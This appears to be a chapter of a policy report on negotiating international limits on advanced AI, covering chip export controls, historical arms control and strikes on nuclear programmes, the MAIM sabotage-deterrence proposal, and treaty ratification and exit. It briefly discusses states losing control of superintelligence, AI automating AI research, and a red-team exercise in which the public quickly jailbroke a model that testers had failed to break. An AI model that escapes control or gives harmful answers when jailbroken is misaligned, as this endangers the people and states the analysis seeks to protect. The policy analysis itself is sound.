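Supporters of the chip controls can make a good argument that the controls help diplomacy. China wants the chips, so the United States has something to offer. Slowing a rival also gives Washington more time, and in the two-state model a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause. Moonshot's reported estimate suggests that the remaining controls could still have a large effect.

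Critics answer that the controls confirm Beijing's suspicions about American intentions. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A Chinese leader who heard that could reasonably conclude that Washington would use superintelligence to dominate China. That belief would make winning the race seem more valuable and a pause seem dangerous. The controls also guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a domestic market. Within weeks of the H20's return to China in 2025, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying it.

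The claim about self-sufficiency is partly right, in that the controls probably sped up a policy that already existed. China set up a large state fund for chip-making in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. But before the controls began in 2022, its AI companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips, and now they have to.

The two-state model gives a rough idea of what easing the controls might do. With the same assumptions as before (W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15 per cent risk from racing) and a capability gap of 0.2, the follower matches a pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If more chips narrowed the gap to 0.1, that threshold would fall to 2.8. The leader's threshold would rise from −0.4 to 0.4, but a worried government would still easily pass it. So a leader that fears catastrophe could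 make a joint pause more likely by giving up part of its advantage, while a leader that mainly fears China would see this only as a loss.

The value of an offer of chips would also depend on how much it raised China's chance of getting them. Suppose Chinese officials think they have a 40 per cent chance of getting the chips they want anyway, through smuggling, rented access, American lobbying or another trade deal. If accepting an AI limit raised that to 60 per cent, the offer would be worth only a fifth of the value of the chips. The United States could make the offer worth more by tightening enforcement, which would lower the first figure, or by making a dependable promise, which would raise the second. It has worked much harder on enforcement. A promise that a later president could cancel will not raise the second figure much, because the United States has withdrawn from the Iran deal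 and repeatedly changed its chip rules.

If the United States offers China AI chips in return for accepting a limit on AI, China could use the chips to break the limit. The United States could reduce this danger by sending the chips in instalments, and only to data centres that inspectors monitor. The prospect of the next delivery would give China a reason to keep complying, and neither side would have to trust the other with everything at once. North Korea received fuel oil in roughly this way in return for freezing its plutonium programme, and the freeze lasted eight years despite late deliveries.

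On present evidence, the chip controls are more useful as a concession than as a threat, because China has already absorbed most of the penalty and could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports if Washington added to it. An offer to relax the controls will lose value as Chinese chips improve.

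## Military threats and arms build-ups as bargaining tools

A government can use its armed forces to seek an agreement in three ways. It can threaten to destroy a rival's programme unless the rival stops. It can attack the programme. An attack needs nobody's consent, so it creates no legal limit by itself, but it may change what the rival will sign afterwards. Or it can build weapons of its own, which gives it something to trade, unlike a threat or an attack, and offer to give them up if the rival does the same.

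### Missiles built to be traded

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in the mid-1970s. This mobile missile carried three nuclear warheads and could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO's ministers responded on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. The alliance would station 572 new American missiles (108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles) in five European countries from late 1983, and in the meantime the United States would offer talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. The Soviet government thus had four years' notice of the deployment and knew it could stop it by agreeing to limits.

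When US-Soviet talks opened in Geneva in November 1981, President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the missiles it already had. The Soviet Union refused. The two chief negotiators sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods in July 1982, but both governments rejected it. The West German parliament confirmed the deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

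Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States limit its research on missile defence before any deal on intermediate-range missiles. That December he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of these missiles and the United States 846.

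The deployment clearly mattered. Soviet leaders especially feared the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and without the new missiles NATO would have had little to trade for the SS-20s. But for more than a year, Gorbachev's predecessors responded by staying away from the talks and moving more missiles of their own into Eastern Europe.

Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with Western Europe, and he later described the SS-20 deployment as a mistake. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. He might therefore have reduced the SS-20s even if NATO had deployed no missiles in response, though probably not to zero.

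Public protest failed to stop the deployment. More than a million West Germans demonstrated in October 1983, but voters in West Germany and Britain had already elected governments that supported the missiles. Protest had more effect on what Washington offered. Reagan's advisers liked the zero option partly because it would appeal to worried Europeans, and some of them expected Moscow to refuse it. When Gorbachev accepted, Western leaders could hardly withdraw an offer they had advertised for six years. The European protesters and the American Nuclear Freeze campaign both influenced the diplomacy without getting what they asked for.

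Governments sometimes keep the weapons they build for bargaining. In 1973 Henry Kissinger supported a new long-range cruise missile partly as something to negotiate over, but then found that the Pentagon wanted to keep it.

The same thing would be even more likely with AI. Data centres, unlike missiles, bring in money, so their owners would lobby to keep them. Deleting a model would also remove less of the threat than destroying a missile does, because researchers would remember what they learned while building the model. Worse, a state that raced ahead to have something to give up would be running the risk that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

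The timetable in the dual-track decision would be easier to copy. NATO told Moscow what it would do, when, and what would make it stop. A government could likewise announce that it will build a very large AI facility in two years unless its rival accepts a joint limit first.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much, and that an attack would be very damaging politically and might only delay the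 programme. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike that September, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

The United States was vastly stronger than China at the time and still held back. Anyone thinking of bombing American or Chinese data centres today would face a far more dangerous opponent.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. The attack closed off one possible source of plutonium, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Saddam Hussein had not yet firmly committed to building a bomb, and that the attack led him to start a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq then accepted binding limits, but it had just lost a war and the UN Security Council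 had set the terms of the ceasefire.

Attacks do not always lead a state to continue its programme in secret. Israel destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, and no evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt it.

The strikes on Iran are the most important recent case. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

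The attacks also deprived inspectors of most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA's estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium still dates from the day the bombing began, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, but the attack prevented the visit. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

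Iran suspended inspectors' access to the bombed sites, but by November 2025 they were back at many of the undamaged ones (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By November 2026, inspectors had spent a full quarter visiting only the Bushehr power station.

*Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) states that the suspension violates Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. Iran may well be breaking its legal duty, but the attacks gave it a stronger reason to do so. Information that helps inspectors find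 the uranium could also help someone bomb it, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

The second war did lead to a written text. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2026, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Both sides had moved a little. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* notes that Trump suggested a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of the permanent ban he had demanded, while Iran was open to a shorter suspension.

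But the memorandum settled very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought it too vague to succeed. Vice President Vance announced that Iran had agreed to readmit inspectors, perhaps that same day, but within hours Iran denied making any new nuclear commitment (Al-Monitor, 2026). The two sides' 60-day deadline for a deal passed in August (Arms Control Association, *Country Resources*). On 1 December Trump said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026).

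| Target | Effect on the programme | Effect on inspections | Binding limits that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 (no attack) | Tested a bomb that October | None | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, keeping its bombs |
| Iraq, 1981 | Lost a reactor, then enriched uranium in secret | Inspectors missed the secret work | Only after defeat in 1991 |
| Syria, 2007 | Lost a suspected reactor, with no sign of rebuilding | One visit to the site | None |
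| Iran, 2025–26 | Lost its main enrichment plants but still has nuclear material | No access to the bombed sites | None by December 2026 |

The attacks delayed programmes, although in Iraq they also encouraged a bigger one, and none of them alone produced a new binding limit. Iran could still sign one, but after two wars nobody can check its stockpile figure, so any limit would be harder to verify than in 2025.

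An attack on an AI project would probably leave even more intact. Iran had to hide hundreds of kilograms of uranium, whereas a developer can keep copies of a model's weights on a few disks. Chips are much harder to replace, so a strike on them could slow further training without eliminating the most advanced model.

### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states threaten sabotage to stop one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI.

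Hendrycks and colleagues think relations between the leading AI powers already follow a pattern of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable a project that came close, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start one.

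MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja's later defence of MAIM, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looks less encouraging after the events of 2026.

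MAIM has four main requirements. States have to see what their rivals are building, be able to disrupt it, know which actions would trigger an attack, and keep any attack from growing into a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues would have states monitor rival AI projects by spying at first and later through inspections, which they could demand by threatening sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that reliable observation is harder than they admit. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis adds that their reasoning is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat that is supposed to win it inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a dash to superintelligence would probably take months to years, which leaves time to notice it, and that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM.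 The second point is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work.

Today's data centres are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They suggest that states formally agree not to build data centres underground for protection, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable.

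Sabotage may do no more than slow a project down. Abecassis points out that developers can restart from a saved copy. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both kept going. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and distributed training to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that better security would defeat the quieter kinds of sabotage and leave missiles as the only effective threat.

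RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well race. In the two-state model's example with equal states and C = 1, racing past a paused rival is worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.50. If successful sabotage leaves the racing state no worse off than if it had paused, racing is worthwhile even when sabotage succeeds nine times in ten. To deter the state, successful sabotage has to leave it worse off than pausing. If sabotage lowers its payoff by an extra 0.05, it must succeed about 60 per cent of the time, and if by 0.10, about 40 per cent.

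Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, even if nobody attacked. This spending would raise the cost of a failed attempt, which answers part of the objection. But if the protection worked, it would make sabotage less likely to succeed.

The clearest threshold they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a state could approach the threshold without ever obviously crossing it. This may already be happening, since no single event marked the start of the speed-up that Amodei described. Hendrycks and Khoja think that vague thresholds can deter too. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly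 what they meant. The comparison is imperfect, because a change in how a laboratory does its research is much easier to miss than a power grid failure.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to control escalation by agreeing on a ladder of responses, which would run from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally military strikes, though they consider strikes unlikely to be needed. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rehman and colleagues worry about a premature attack based on bad intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that both governments must already believe advanced AI is dangerous, because a government that thinks it harmless would see sabotage as ordinary aggression and might retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race for superintelligence would create these risks anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum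 cannot tell whether racing or deterrence is more likely to end in nuclear war, and nobody seems to have good evidence either way.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The result is quite sensitive to his guesses, since lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent. The estimate is also only for a delay, and a treaty would be a further step.

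### A path to a treaty, or a substitute for one

Sabotage could lead to a treaty if both governments found it too dangerous. Each would be guessing at what the other was building, and a wrong guess could start a war, so both might come to prefer inspections to spying. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would adopt verification to protect their ordinary AI services from attack, and could eventually install joint off-switches. Plan A similarly suggests letting each country disable the other's new chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence could give states time to cooperate, though they are unsure whether trying it is wise.

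The ABM Treaty offers some support for this path because it gave legal force to a vulnerability that both superpowers already lived with, although they reached the treaty without attacking each other's missile sites.

MAIM could also substitute for a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues say it can stabilise relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations" and dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unworkable. A government confident that it could sabotage any dangerous project might see no reason to accept limits on its own projects. Sabotage also depends on secret access to a rival's systems, and a government might refuse any inspection that could expose that access. After several rounds of sabotage, each side would probably be less willing to admit the other's inspectors, as Iran has been.

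The outcome would depend partly on the threshold. Abecassis recommends setting it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States can observe these more easily than research, and could write the same limits into a treaty. A threat tied to those limits would help prepare for verification, but it would also mean giving up more of AI's benefits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

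### Clauses on force in draft treaties

Some people who want a treaty would write the use of force into it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". One draft treaty against superintelligence has since turned this idea into an article on "Protective Actions". It would work as follows:

1. A party needs credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, or is about to. The target can be a state that never joined.
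2. Except in an emergency, it first tries measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. It may then sabotage the project, seize chips or use military force against AI hardware. The action has to be necessary and proportionate, and it may not be a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
4. It publishes a statement of its reasons and of the conditions under which it will stop.
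5. The treaty's council reviews the action. Other parties agree not to treat a properly limited action as aggression or to retaliate.

The middle-power proposal's self-defence clause, which would treat research on superintelligence as an imminent attack in extreme cases, makes a related claim.

Both ideas are hard to reconcile with existing law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, though the United States and China can each veto the decision, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

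Many lawyers accept that a state may use force just before an attack begins. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate. In 2004 a UN panel on security threats similarly said that a state could respond to an imminent attack, but had to take a more distant danger to the Security Council.

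A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year would fail this test. Its developer may also intend no attack, and Article 51 does not mention accidents. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter, although Israel had called it self-defence.

The best counterargument is that, with superintelligence, waiting until just before an attack could be too late. Since 2002 the United States has argued for a broader definition of imminence that accounts for a weapon's destructiveness. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. Norms may change, but few weaker countries are likely to welcome a rule that lets a stronger one decide when their research has become an attack. The law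 is less clear on sabotage that destroys nothing physical, because states disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force.

A treaty cannot create its own exception to the UN Charter, because under Article 103 a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other agreement. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. The "Protective Actions" article would have a better legal basis against the treaty's own parties, because they would have agreed to it in advance. The African Union provides a partial precedent. Its members gave it the right to intervene in any of them to stop genocide and other grave crimes. Lawyers still disagree about whether a government can give such consent in advance and whether it can later withdraw it.

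The article would also affect states unevenly. Nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, the two leading developers, because both have nuclear weapons, so weaker states would face most of the risk. Each party would also judge the evidence for itself before acting, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how badly a government can misjudge such evidence.

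Threats of force can also make a treaty less secure in law. Under the Vienna Convention's rule on force, a government that signed an AI treaty because another had threatened to bomb its data centres could later argue that the treaty had never bound it. The INF Treaty did not have this weakness, because NATO stationed its missiles with the host countries' consent and never threatened to fire them if Moscow refused to sign.

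## After signature: ratification, compliance and withdrawal

A government that signs a treaty under threat may later argue that it was never bound. Governments that sign willingly can also fail to ratify, cheat or leave. A government's reasons for signing affect how likely each of these outcomes is.

### The price of ratification

In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 senators can always block one. The 17 least populous states, with about 7 per cent of the country's people, together elect 34 senators.

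President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and a large majority of the public supported it, but on 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Even Richard Lugar, a Republican who had worked on arms control for years, voted no. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States, ratify it.

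Clinton had a problem that Nixon did not. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain it with a model in which a politician values a given level of military effort at

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)

Here m is the share of national resources that goes to the military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about influence abroad compared with spending at home. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one. Suppose both countries spend 10 per cent and a treaty would cut both to 8.

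| | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats and stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.3) | 1.050 | 1.070 | 1.053 |
| Hawk (g = 0.6) | 1.200 | 1.220 | 1.187 |

A dovish president prefers the treaty to no treaty even if the rival cheats, so undecided senators can't learn from the president's support whether the rival will comply. A hawkish president prefers the treaty only if the rival complies, so a hawk's support is evidence that the rival will.

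A dovish president therefore needs the endorsement of a hawkish senator who knows the subject, and may have to offer him a concession to get it. Suppose the senator belongs to the other party and values denying the president a victory at 0.025. He would want a concession worth at least 0.005 to endorse a treaty the rival country will keep, and at least 0.038 to endorse one it will break. A concession worth 0.01 would win his support only for a treaty the rival will keep, so other senators can trust his endorsement even though they know he got something in return. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. It is usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

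They test the idea on two pairs of treaties. Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won approval for the agreements of 1972 and 2002. Carter nearly had a deal to ratify the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in return for higher defence spending, but a series of crises with the Soviet Union then made the necessary concessions too great. Obama won Senate approval for New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, by agreeing to a major modernisation of the American arsenal. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), he also waited until after the midterm elections, which made it politically safer for a few moderate Republicans to support the treaty. The vote was 71 to 26, four more than needed had every senator been present.

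Hawks may have to make concessions for their treaties too, though. NIPP (2021), an American institute sceptical of arms control, points out that the Nixon administration also presented its 1972 agreement as good for security only if the country modernised its nuclear forces. This fits the theory if Nixon was making concessions to his own military and Obama was making them to the Senate as well, but two pairs of cases are too few to be sure how much more doves have to concede.

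Voters had little to do with the Senate's approval of New START. A Pew survey just before the vote found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. A campaign that gets an AI treaty signed would have to keep going until the Senate votes.

The premium is especially dangerous for an AI treaty. Obama could win votes with new submarines without undermining New START, because the treaty capped the total number of weapons. If a president won votes for a cap on training runs by offering more military data centres, those centres would add to the compute available for a breakout, which in Gan's model shortens the time the other side has to respond. Funding defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would be a much safer way to win votes.

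A US president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by making an agreement that needs only a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or a political commitment that needs no vote. Obama made a political commitment with Iran in 2015, and his successor left it easily. But Senate approval also offers limited protection against withdrawal. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and later presidents withdrew from both without asking the Senate.

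### Whether treaties change what states do

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the first systematic review of the evidence, which they and their colleagues published in 2022. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. They converted very different outcomes, such as trade and child labour, to a common statistical scale, then pooled the 82 studies that reported their results in enough detail.

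Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The reviewers found no such pattern for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

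Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This goes further than their evidence allows, as figures in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* show.

| Subject of the treaties | Number reviewed | Number with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 |

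The case for enforcement outside trade thus depends on two environmental treaties. No security treaty in the review had enforcement, so the review provides no evidence on whether enforcement would make one work better. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, probably because each government gains every day from the other's compliance and can quickly withdraw its own concessions if the other cheats.

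The review also represents arms control poorly because it covered only treaties with more than two parties. That leaves out SALT, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and every START agreement, which are the closest models for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Security treaties are also hard to study statistically because they try to prevent rare events. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that statistical studies have reached different results on how the Non-Proliferation Treaty affects the spread of nuclear weapons. A companion CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, considers the wider evidence and concludes that the treaty probably did help.

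The finding on oversight is not a good reason to drop verification from an AI treaty, because oversight in human rights treaties mostly means a committee that reads reports from the governments it is judging, which is different from counting missiles or chips on site.

Some treaties appeared to do harm. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. But governments choose which treaties to join, and conditions in the countries that joined may already have been getting worse. One study of the Convention against Torture found less torture among signatories a year after they signed, while another found more.

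Studies also found larger treaty effects when measured at signature than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations may matter more than the resulting law, because officials, campaigners and journalists are all paying attention during them. But governments may also sign after changing course. The United States, for example, stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, four years before it signed the test ban, and did not resume for at least 25 years after the Senate rejected the treaty.

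For AI, the least promising model in the review is a broad human rights treaty with many members and no penalties, which fairly describes the Council of Europe's convention. Smaller negotiating groups did better (Poirier mentions fewer than about five countries), which is encouraging for a deal between the United States and China that others join later. Such a deal could also borrow what seems to make trade treaties work. If each side regularly received something it wanted, such as monitored chips or rare earths, it would have a reason to comply even without a court.

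### From START to nothing

The American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons are the longest test of whether two rivals can stay inside a limit.

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit on each side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Never ratified, but both sides mostly kept to it until 1986 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired in December 2009 |
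| START II | 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | Never entered into force |
| SORT | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired in February 2026 |

As *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) explains, START I was the first agreement to make major cuts in both warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it, leaving some of its strategic weapons outside Russia, in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three agreed to give them up, and the treaty entered into force in December 1994.

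START II failed because Russia's parliament had made its approval depend on the United States staying in the ABM Treaty. The day after the American withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. SORT, which Bush and Putin had signed a few weeks earlier, was easy to ratify partly because it required so little. It was barely two pages long and had no inspections of its own.

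New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the only extension its text allowed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the limits. In September 2025 he proposed that both countries observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired, according to Devyatkin (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

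Those six months passed without a new treaty. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump wants a deal that includes China, but China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

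Legal status was a poor guide to how long these limits lasted. SALT II restrained both countries for about seven years without being in force, because each preferred the limits to an unrestricted arms race. The ABM Treaty had almost unanimous Senate approval but ended when one president no longer wanted it. New START's expiry date also did damage, because both governments had to negotiate a replacement when they were barely cooperating on anything.

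### How an AI agreement might end

A limit on AI that nobody can relax would block the technology's benefits even after researchers had learned to make it safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when and how the parties should loosen a limit. He assumes that NATO's members and China, but not some weaker AI powers, have signed an agreement capping the compute used for training, and that no party can switch off another's data centres.

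Finke rates seven ways to end or relax the agreement against four standards. Accuracy is whether a condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability is whether everyone can tell it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps, and precedent is how well similar terms have worked before.

| Way to end or relax the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
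| No condition, so all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
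| Leave the condition to be decided later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The precedent rating for the first option fits Finke's discussion as well as any single rating can, since the UN Charter has no exit clause but few arms treaties follow its example. Some of the other ratings look generous. For example, Finke rates an absence of incidents as highly verifiable, yet he writes that it may be unclear whether the AI, its user or its maker caused an incident, and that someone could stage incidents to keep the limit in place.

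Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Given those priorities, preparedness is the best of the rated options. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. But nobody knows how to define sufficient preparedness, and a test that looks strict may not be. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to find a single method that would make an AI system give harmful answers to all ten test questions, and failed. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

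He therefore recommends leaving the condition until later, as governments did with the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. For AI, the limits would apply from the start and only the terms for relaxing them would come later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those terms. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

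Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The parties would therefore have time to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study. A state that gives notice at least announces what it is doing, so its rivals don't have to detect it. But a cap on training would let that state spend the four months building data centres, and every other party would have to keep enough chips ready to do the same.

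The default is a bigger weakness, because if the agreement ends whenever the parties fail to agree, the government that most wants to race only has to refuse for five years. New START had the same kind of deadline, and distrust was enough to end it. If the cap instead continued until the parties agreed to relax it, the most cautious government would have the advantage, and states might refuse to sign. A compromise would be to let the cap rise slowly and automatically if there is no agreement, so that neither side gets everything it wants by refusing to negotiate.

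North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under the treaty's withdrawal clause, and many governments still do not accept that it validly left. Finke would leave such a clause out of an AI agreement if no outsider could build frontier AI. Under the law of treaties, a state could then normally leave only if all the others consented. That would make the commitment legally firmer, but a nuclear power that wanted to leave would probably do so anyway.

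### Gray's objection

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states which might fight each other won't accept serious limits on their arms, so arms control is possible only when it is least needed, between states friendly enough that they wouldn't fight anyway. If he was right, the United States and China will sign an AI treaty only after their rivalry has stopped being dangerous.

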